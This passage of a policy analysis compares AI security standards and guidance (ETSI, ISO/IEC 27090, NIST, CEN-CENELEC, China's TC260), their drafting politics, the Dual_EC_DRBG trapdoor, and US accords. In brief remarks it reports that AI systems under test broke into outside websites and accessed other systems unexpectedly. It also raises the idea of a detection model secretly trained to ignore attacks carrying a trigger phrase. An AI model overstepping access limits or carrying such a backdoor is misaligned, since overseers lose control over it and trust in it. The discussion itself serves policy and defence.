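Sharing sources doesn't keep the documents up to date with one another, either. ETSI's standard cites NIST's taxonomy beside its principle on evaluating threats, but it cites the January 2024 edition, which NIST had replaced more than eight months before ETSI adopted the standard.

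Some of the organisations have now agreed to coordinate through a group called MOSAIC. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, lists NIST, OWASP and itself among the founders, but does not list any of the formal standards bodies behind EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27090 or prEN 18282. Van der Veer said the group's job "is not to build another framework". MOSAIC could produce better crosswalks, but the standards bodies would still have to change their own texts.

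### Whether AI security is mostly ordinary security

Much of what ETSI requires is ordinary security practice. This suggests that adding a few AI-specific controls to ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53 could replace the separate AI documents, which would be simpler than merging them.

The AI Exchange supports part of this argument. It tells organisations that, unless they train their own models, most of the controls they need are familiar, and that they should extend their existing security programme. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) similarly argues that basic precautions would probably have prevented recent breaches in which AI systems under test broke into outside websites, including the AI platform Hugging Face. It also argues that poor monitoring let most of these breaches go unnoticed until long afterwards.

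Their examples show that leading AI companies neglect ordinary security. But the AI systems in those cases were doing the attacking, so the examples don't show that ordinary security is enough to protect against poisoning or injection. A company could isolate its test systems perfectly and still train a model on the rewritten web pages.

The Exchange also gives reasons for treating AI differently. A language model accepts almost any sentence as input, and nobody can specify in advance exactly how it will respond to each one. Tests can show how it behaves under particular conditions but can't prove that it is secure. A small change to the prompt, the model or its sources of information can make earlier test results unreliable. A general control that requires a company to test its software before release is still useful, but it doesn't specify which attacks to try or when to repeat the tests.

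Companies that train models also need defences that a conventional security team may not know how to build. One is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The Exchange assigns such work to data scientists and model engineers. Adding "use adversarial training where appropriate" to ISO/IEC 27001 would be of little use without a longer document explaining how to do it.

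The answer therefore depends on what a company does. A firm that rents a chatbot could probably manage with its existing standard and a short supplement on suppliers, permissions and sensitive data. A firm that trains models needs much more, and its supplement might be as long as a separate document.

NIST's overlays build on SP 800-53, while CEN-CENELEC are writing a separate document that covers only AI-specific security. Both avoid repeating ordinary security rules, but NIST's overlays let an organisation keep one list of controls. Putting everything into ISO/IEC 27001 would also require a faster way to update the AI-specific advice, because ISO and IEC took nine years to replace the standard's 2013 edition.

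### Protecting the most valuable models

The five texts give less help to a company that wants to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and, as the Exchange points out, prepare attacks on the original without anyone noticing.

ETSI requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights and separate environments for development, with access limited to what each task needs. NCSC and CISA distinguish between an attacker who obtains the weights directly and one who reconstructs a model by querying it. They recommend standard security practices against direct theft. They acknowledge that attackers differ in sophistication and tell readers to consider their own threats, but they don't set out stronger measures for more sophisticated attackers.

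ISO/IEC 27090 covers model theft, but IsecT criticise it for largely ignoring insiders, whom a state might bribe or threaten. CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting a system's outputs, responses or interfaces. That description fits copying a model by querying it, but the draft doesn't cover conventional attacks, such as breaking into a server and taking the files. NIST's taxonomy also covers extracting a model through queries, but it isn't a plan for defending a data centre.

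Other texts give more specific advice. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must state which attackers their security should stop. They must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. A company could count foreign governments in the last group, but the code's minimum list doesn't name them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack the security of weights and proposes five levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states. The paper recommends storing weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and preparing for insider threats. A company can use the five levels to match its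 defences to a particular kind of attacker, which it cannot do with the word "proportionate" alone.

RAND's report is neither official guidance nor a formal standard. RAND contributed to the NCSC and CISA guidelines, but those came out six months before its report, and ETSI doesn't list the report among the references in EN 304 223. A developer of one of the world's most capable models could therefore comply with that European Standard using protections that would not stop a determined state, if the auditor accepted them as proportionate.

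## Who may write the rules, and who can read them

Much depends on phrases like "proportionate protections", so it matters who chose the wording and whether outsiders can check it. Employees of AI companies sit on the committees that write formal standards, and readers have to buy many of the finished texts. Official guidance is free, but some of the agencies that produce it also spy on other countries.

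### The case for committees

Defenders of formal standards argue that no single company or government controls the text. Any interested organisation can apply to join its national standards body, countries vote on the result, and members can appeal. In CEN and CENELEC, populous countries have more votes, under a system taken from the EU's Treaty of Nice, according to *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people who belong to no standards body can still comment during the public enquiry.

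The EU also funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that all four follow JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act standards. The small-business organisation runs the working group responsible for the quality management standard. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or any member country can formally object to it.

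These protections are weaker than they look. The four organisations have no vote, and each one's grants average between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year and have to cover every subject, not just AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that academics and civil society are free to take part but often lack the resources or don't know that they can. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) adds that complying with the standards will cost companies significant sums every year, which is hardest on start-ups. CEN and CENELEC have also allowed some delayed AI standards to skip the final national vote.

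### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. The most detailed public count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group searched mainly on LinkedIn and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
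| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company employees on the committee worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person there, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The sample is incomplete, since the European Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts. The Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry still made up the majority, but thirteen months later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. It based this on a questionnaire that one of JTC 21's task groups had launched in March 2025, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't open.

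Both claims could be true of the same committee if the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. If the 24 consultants were not counted as business, companies would make up 38% of the campaigners' sample. Some consultants may be independent and others may be working for a technology company, but they don't have to say publicly which clients they represent.

A company's influence also depends on how many national committees it can join. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to make similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. These accounts are anonymous, but the membership lists that some national bodies publish make them plausible. Industry holds more than half of the seats on the French,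 British and Dutch AI committees, and two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society.

ETSI may be more exposed to this criticism, because companies can join it directly. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions a report that the Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. If the report is right, the Commission's distrust of ETSI's membership is partly why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity.

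Most of the critics worry more about fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, than about security. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, propose that the Commission preside over drafting where providers' interests conflict with other people's. They would leave interoperability and minimum health and safety to the standards bodies, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

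Protection from attack fits better in the part they would leave to the standards bodies, because a company also suffers when someone poisons its model. But the company doesn't bear all the harm. If an attacker manipulates a tool that ranks job applications, the applicants it wrongly rejects will probably never find out, while the company pays for the defences. A committee made up mostly of providers could settle for weaker defences than those applicants would want.

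### Standards as part of EU law

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, sued its supplier Irish Asphalt over crushed stone that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell and crack a building. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. In October 2016 the EU court ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes a reference to it. This holds even though a private body wrote the text, partly because the Commission requests such standards, monitors the work and decides whether to cite the result.

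If standards are part of the law, people need to be able to read them. In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed this decision and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

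The groups' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of European standardisation, arguing that national bodies could no longer sell texts that the Commission had to give away, according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). The change has been smaller so far. National bodies have set up platforms for consulting cited standards, and they still sell copies. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024. According to the Official Journal of the EU's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argued that it should have consulted them and considered international standards separately from harmonised ones.

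In April 2026 the Court of Justice extended the principle to international standards in a case about ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* explains that when an EU directive refers to such standards, people must be able to read them for free, and the EU must pay for that access. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it did not affect their copyright.

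### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory used the 2016 and 2024 rulings in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In July 2025 it argued that if harmonised standards are EU law, the Commission must make sure that the process of writing them is open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
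- ensure that consultants disclose their clients
- make minutes and working documents public
- improve the balance of interests on the committees

The Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely. It reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and that about a dozen had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. The problems they found included the level of detail in the technical requirements.

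It rejected most of the rest. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It did not hold a list of affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also opposed applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, which would exclude people who work for AI providers. Excluding them would be a serious loss for security, since many of the people who have defended large AI systems against attacks work for those companies.

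The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied, pointing out in April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes and participant lists (letter in European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

On 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. She announced this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By 5 December, the Commission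 did not appear to have replied publicly.

Disclosing consultants' clients would probably help a security standard more than the other three demands would. It would let other members see when an expert who calls a control too expensive is working for a company that would have to pay for it.

### What readers have to pay

Unlike ETSI and NIST, CEN and CENELEC charge for their texts. They sell them through their national members, so the price of the draft prEN 18282 depends on where a company buys it. That cost hardly matters to a bank but may matter more to a start-up, especially if it has to buy the other AI Act standards too.

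The 2024 ruling does not cover drafts. If the Commission cites the finished cybersecurity standard, people will be entitled to read it for free, as they should already be able to read EN 18286. ISO/IEC 27090 will stay behind a paywall unless EU law starts to rely on it or ISO and IEC change their policy.

The texts also differ in how freely readers can reuse them. NIST's publications are generally free of copyright in the United States, so a software company can copy the controls into its product or publish a crosswalk that quotes them in full. It needs permission to do either with a CEN or ISO standard.

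ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC charge for their standards because they need the money. They use it to organise the work and check its quality, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). ETSI can give its standards away because it is funded largely by membership fees, many of them from companies. It is also the European body that gives companies the most direct role in writing standards.

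### The random number generator with a hidden key

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which helped write the joint guides on deploying AI systems and protecting their data, also collects foreign intelligence. Such an agency has reasons to want its own country's systems secure and other countries' systems open to attack. NIST does not spy, but it has to consult the NSA on security standards, and it has published a flawed algorithm that came from the NSA.

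Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating them, appeared in an ISO/IEC standard in 2005 and in NIST's guidance in 2006. It used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

At each step, the generator multiplied Q by a secret number *s* and released most of the result as output. It multiplied P by the same *s* to get the next secret number. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, they can take one block of output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, and multiply each resulting point by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which gives them the next secret number and all the generator's later output.

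The published documents gave P and Q but did not explain how they were chosen. Two cryptographers at Certicom had described the possible trapdoor in a patent application in January 2005, before either document came out. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the problem at a cryptography conference in 2007. NIST, ISO and IEC all kept the generator in their documents at the time.

In September 2013 the New York Times reported that secret NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. According to the newspaper, the NSA had also pushed the generator on the international committee and eventually become the standard's sole editor. That month NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2015 it dropped the generator from the final revision of its guidance. ISO and IEC also removed it from their standard.

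The consensus process failed as a check here. National delegations approved the method, and the warnings came from individual researchers who could study a published text. The committee's approval may even have done harm by making an NSA design look like an international one.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two more designs in 2013, Simon and Speck. Both are ciphers, methods of encrypting data, for small devices with little computing power. The United States proposed that SC 27, the subcommittee that later produced ISO/IEC 27090, add them to an existing standard on such ciphers.

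This time delegates resisted. Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel suspected the NSA of promoting ciphers it knew how to break. The agency offered to drop the weaker versions, but critics still thought it had not properly explained its design choices. In April 2018 the committee abandoned the project.

Nobody had broken the full ciphers, and the delegates rejected them mainly because they distrusted the designer. Their distrust was reasonable after Dual_EC_DRBG, and a committee of countries can reject a design for that reason, which readers of American guidance can't do. But the check depended on delegates whom a leak had made suspicious. It also covered only one committee, and later in 2018 another subcommittee of JTC 1 published both ciphers in standards for radio tags.

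### Whether the danger carries over to AI security

An agency would find it much harder to hide a trapdoor in today's AI security texts, because EN 304 223 and NIST's taxonomy consist of ordinary sentences, with no constants of unknown origin. A reader can judge whether recording the source of training data is a good idea, regardless of who suggested it.

An agency that had found a new way to manipulate foreign AI systems might prefer to leave the method out of its guidance. There is no evidence that any agency has done this with AI guidance, but a vote would not reveal it, because delegates can't object to the omission of an attack they have never heard of. Outside research is a better protection, and these texts already rely on it heavily.

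The risk would be closer to that of Dual_EC_DRBG if agencies began to supply components along with their advice, such as a test dataset or a model for detecting prompt injection. Nobody can fully predict a model's behavior by inspecting the numbers it consists of, and its maker could train it to ignore attacks that contain a certain phrase. Before including such a model in a standard, a committee would need to know how its makers had trained it, and should refuse it if they would not say.

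## Whether governments want a common text

A country can vote for an international standard and still write its own rules at home. The United States and China both send delegations to the ISO/IEC subcommittees on security and AI, but neither seems to have based domestic rules on ISO/IEC 27090, which is less than two months old. American officials have recently left much of the rule-writing to AI companies, while China has turned its regulator's requirements into a national standard.

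### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

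- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the result as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to possible laws later.

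On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

These are company rules, neither formal standards nor official guidance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling them "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Each company appears to be writing its own rules, and no agency has to approve them because the pledge is voluntary.

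The companies may still end up with a shared text. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects them to form a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets rules for its own industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and used to oversee such a body for American stockbrokers. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety by themselves, and suggests giving allies such as the UK's AI Security Institute a forum in the new body. Allies could then comment on an American text, but would not have the vote they have in ISO.

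The January standards mainly concern what models do, rather than attacks on them. The White House says the controls should ensure that models do not access other systems in unexpected ways, as several did during tests. Monitoring for this could also catch an attacker who hijacks an agent to break into a server, but it would probably miss someone who poisons a recruitment tool or copies a model's weights.

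The task force has separate plans that deal more directly with attacks. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its rules), according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risks, including those to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February.

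Mascellino's account of the accord mentions neither NIST nor ISO. Auditors could still use NIST or ISO documents, because they need something to check a company against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the signatories did not define who may carry out the assessments or what makes an assessor independent. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, but the gap is real, because two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. ISO and IEC already publish requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which could partly settle who is qualified.

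A private text, written by neither a government nor a standards committee, could fill the gap instead. Desai describes a new service from the accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC. The service combines an established type of audit report with AIUC's own certification for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter. If the six companies chose something like this, American practice could settle around it.

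### Secret tests and pending bills

The US government has also been developing tests that other countries cannot read. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to "rapidly develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks" for advanced AI, in the words of the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that NIST, CISA and other bodies had 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models the framework covers. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

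Keeping some tests secret makes sense, since a developer that had seen a test could train a model to pass it. But foreign committees cannot adopt a secret text, and foreign companies cannot prepare to meet it.

Congress has not settled the matter either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposed SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, which also houses NIST, and let the government block dangerous models. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

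"Standards" in these debates often means legal duties. When FRONTIER's sponsors introduced it in July, they promised uniform national standards on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These would replace differing state laws, which is a different aim from agreeing on standards with Europe or Japan. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is closer to technical standardisation, because its sponsors want "standards, metrics, and evaluation tools" for AI.

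A new regulator could bring American rules closer to international ones even if Congress didn't intend that, because the 1995 law that favours consensus standards would apply to the regulator unless Congress exempted it. But the regulator could easily justify not using ISO/IEC 27090, which contains no requirements to enforce.

Critics of self-regulation want binding rules, but not necessarily international ones. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to make the government, not AI companies, responsible for setting mandatory standards. They also asked Congress to let states go further. Such a law would give the public more say over the rules, but a company could have to follow several texts within the United States alone.

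### How China turned guidance into a standard

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have needed a security assessment and a government filing if their service could influence public opinion. In February 2024, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a technical document, TC260-003, that explained what to assess. Companies had to use it to prepare their filings, although it was not a national standard.

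On 25 April 2025 the Chinese authorities issued a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but the difference is small for a company that needs the regulator's approval.

China took 14 months to turn the technical document into a standard, longer than the ten months from Britain's published code to ETSI's European Standard, but the Chinese process requires less outside agreement. The same committee handled both texts, and it works under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is in charge of the filings. Companies can comment and help with drafting, but the government does not have to persuade foreign delegations to accept the text or wait for another authority to give it legal weight. British officials had to persuade foreign delegations, and their text still lacks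 legal weight in the EU.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and TC260-003 covers both. Some of its provisions would fit in EN 304 223. For example, it requires providers to keep the environment where they train a model separate from the one where customers use it, watch for malicious inputs, and audit their software.

Much more of the document is about content. Its appendix lists 31 risks in training data and outputs, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and none is an attack on the system. Providers may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. They must keep at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. An auditor can check these figures more easily than a phrase such as "proportionate protections", but a provider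 could meet them all with a model that follows instructions hidden in a CV.

Governments elsewhere would not accept China's political requirements for what models may write, and China is unlikely to drop them. They could still agree on guidance about attacks, because data poisoning works the same way whatever a government thinks a model should be allowed to write. China already publishes its own edition of ISO/IEC 27001, as GB/T 22080, and could do the same with ISO/IEC 27090 while keeping its content rules in a separate standard.

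### Declarations and Asian guidelines

Other governments have called for common principles more often than for a common technical text. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. None of these is a standard on attacks, although independent checks would again require choosing a text to check against.

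France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. The alerts might improve security more than the promise of testing, because standards committees could use them to learn which attacks had worked. But the signatories did not agree on requirements that a standards body could copy.

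The EU is also seeking a wider agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make a global AI pact more likely. The EU's technology commissioner is pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Even if the negotiations succeed, the EU would still need its own standards for the AI Act.

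Singapore has been more practical. Its Cyber Security Agency published *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide that refers readers to the OWASP community's material and to ATLAS, an American database of attacks on AI. A year earlier, Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk matching the parts of Singapore's AI Verify testing framework to those of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Japan later published crosswalks between its own guidelines for business and the same NIST framework. These crosswalks cover AI risk in general, but the method would work for security.

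Japan, Singapore and South Korea also endorsed the NCSC and CISA guidelines in 2023. Governments can apparently endorse a text they did not write without giving up their own, perhaps because endorsement commits them to little. Companies in these countries sell heavily abroad, so their governments gain from staying compatible with several large markets even if those markets never agree on one standard.

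### What trade rules require

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments a legal reason to use international standards. Under Article 2.4, a country that writes compulsory technical rules for products must base them on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective. A rule that follows an international standard and serves one of the main listed objectives is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

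Countries have enforced this obligation. The European Communities once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifying word. Peru challenged the rule and won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body also decided that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate.

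That burden would be heavy in a dispute over AI security. A country challenging the EU's requirements would have to show that ISO/IEC 27090, which is only guidance, could achieve the purpose of Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The EU could also reply that it had used ISO/IEC 27090, since the EU's draft standard takes a definition from it. ETSI's EN 304 223 would help the challenger even less. Most of the world's national standards bodies can't vote on European Standards, so the text probably doesn't count as an international standard under the agreement.

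The obligation has other gaps:

- It covers products, while customers often use AI as an online service. The WTO's agreement on services has weaker rules on standards.
- It exempts specifications that governments write for their own purchases, which covers much of the use of NIST's SP 800-53.
- National security is a legitimate objective, so a government can argue that an international standard offers too little protection.

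Voluntary official guidance can still fall under the WTO agreement. The agreement's definition of a "standard" includes documents written without consensus, and its code of good practice calls for standards bodies to start from international standards, with exceptions similar to those in Article 2.4. A country that wanted to force NIST to use ISO/IEC 27090 would have a weak case.

### What exporters gain from agreement

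Companies can avoid most of the cost of repeated assessments without identical rules. Suppose three markets each require an assessment that costs one unit, and 80% of the work is the same in all three. A company pays three units if every authority insists on its own assessment. If each authority accepts evidence from the others for the shared work, the company pays one unit for the first assessment and 0.2 units in each of the other two markets, or 1.4 in total. One text accepted everywhere would reduce the total to one unit.

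The figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real overlap for AI, but the example shows why exporters may press harder for governments to accept one another's evidence than for a single standard. Shared evidence saves 1.6 of the two units that complete agreement would save, and legislatures can keep their own requirements. However, authorities have to trust foreign laboratories and auditors, which is difficult when the supplier comes from a rival country.

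Large companies can also afford to comply with differing national rules when small ones can't. A company that already has compliance teams in Brussels, Washington and Beijing may not mind rules that keep a smaller competitor out of two of those markets, so it might support a common text less than it says in public.

### Why governments keep their own texts

Governments also see standards as a way to help their own industries. The Trump administration wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House then viewed AI innovation as a race, primarily with China. The administration also called in the plan for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. An administration with these aims has reason to take part in ISO,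 if only to stop China from shaping its standards, but little reason to accept a text that other countries wrote.

Britain's ambition to make its code a "global standard" was friendlier but somewhat similar. Governments usually favor a common text more when they wrote the first draft, because their own companies already comply and foreign companies have to catch up.

National security gives governments reasons both for and against a common text. Allies want to share knowledge of attacks, as the joint guides from their cyber agencies show, and a model stolen from one country can be used against another. But governments may want stricter rules for systems that run their armed forces or power grids. They could still share a common text for systems such as a shop's chatbot or a bank's fraud detector.

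Differences in law are harder to resolve than disagreements over technical terms, such as the definition of data poisoning, which diplomats could settle quickly. The EU needs text that fits Article 15(5) of its AI Act, China needs to police content, and the American government is still deciding whether to regulate.

### Common terms with separate requirements

Governments will most likely share much of their vocabulary for attacks but keep their own requirements. European countries already adopt common standards, so Europe will probably have one regional set of requirements, while the United States and China each keep national ones. Smaller exporting countries will link their guidance to whichever of these sets of requirements their companies need to meet. This forecast is more reliable for the next five years than for the next twenty, because product evaluation took 16 years to get from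 the Orange Book to an international standard.

ISO and IEC could bring governments closer to a common text by writing requirements for protecting AI systems and letting national authorities replace certain annexes, as they did for cryptographic modules. Governments would share the structure and most of the tests but keep control of the parts they care about most. A country would have to propose this, and none appears to have done so.

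| Outcome | What governments would have to do | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| One international text | Use the same ISO/IEC requirements in place of their own | ISO and IEC approve testable requirements, and both the EU and the United States refer to them |
| A few regional texts | Follow the requirements of a neighbour or a large trading partner | Countries outside Europe make EN 304 223 or the AI Act standard the basis of their own rules, or US allies adopt NIST's overlays |
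| Common terms, national requirements | Agree on the names of attacks and accept some foreign evidence | National texts cite the same definitions, crosswalks multiply, and authorities recognise one another's tests |

Some of this evidence could arrive soon. If the six American companies publish their minimum standards after 31 January, outsiders will be able to see whether the standards refer to NIST or ISO and resemble one another. China's next revision of GB/T 45654 would be more informative, because it could move the provisions on attacks into a separate standard, which would make them much easier to align with an international text. The best evidence would be an authority in one bloc accepting a security test done in another without repeating it.
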